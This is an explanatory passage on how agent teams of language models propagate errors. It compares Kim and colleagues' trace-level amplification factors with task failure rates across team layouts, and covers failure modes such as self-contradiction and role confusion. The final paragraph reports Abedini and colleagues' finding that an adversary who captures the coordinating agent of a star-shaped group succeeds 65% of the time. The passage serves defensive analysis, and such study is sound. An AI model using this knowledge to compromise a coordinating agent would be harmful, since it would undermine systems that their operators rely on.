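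The best-known result in Kim and colleagues' paper is that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The version revised in 2026 distinguishes these figures from the rate at which teams fail their tasks. Kim and colleagues call them "trace-level" factors, which are estimates of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced. For failed tasks, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

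The larger figures can't be multiples of the task failure rate, because a single agent failed 53% of the time on average and no team can fail 17 times as often. The table compares the trace-level factors with the failure rates implied by the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
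| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some direct links | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The trace-level factor had no clear effect of its own on performance when Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. The evidence supports the claim that teams of independent agents failed somewhat more often than the other teams, but not that a coordinator makes a system four times more reliable.

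The independent agents also could not benefit from redundancy. A final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result. In von Neumann's bundles, by contrast, a majority vote removes the errors of the minority. The other teams could correct some mistakes. Agents contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases when they worked independently, 11.5% when they debated and 9.1% when they had a coordinator.

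More links also created new kinds of mistakes, such as two agents misunderstanding who should do what. These mistakes occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 3.2% with debate, but in 12.4% when a team had both a coordinator and direct links. Whether a team helped depended on the task. A coordinator improved results by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, and reduced them by 50% in a planning game where each step depended on the last.

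A coordinator that catches accidents may do little against an adversary, who can target the coordinator itself. In Abedini and colleagues' six-member groups, an adversary who captured a member at random would have succeeded about 31% of the time in a star, where the coordinator is the hub, and 33% in a fully connected group. An adversary who could choose whom to capture in the star would have taken the hub and succeeded 65% of the time. Making the coordinator harder to capture is therefore probably worth more than adding members.
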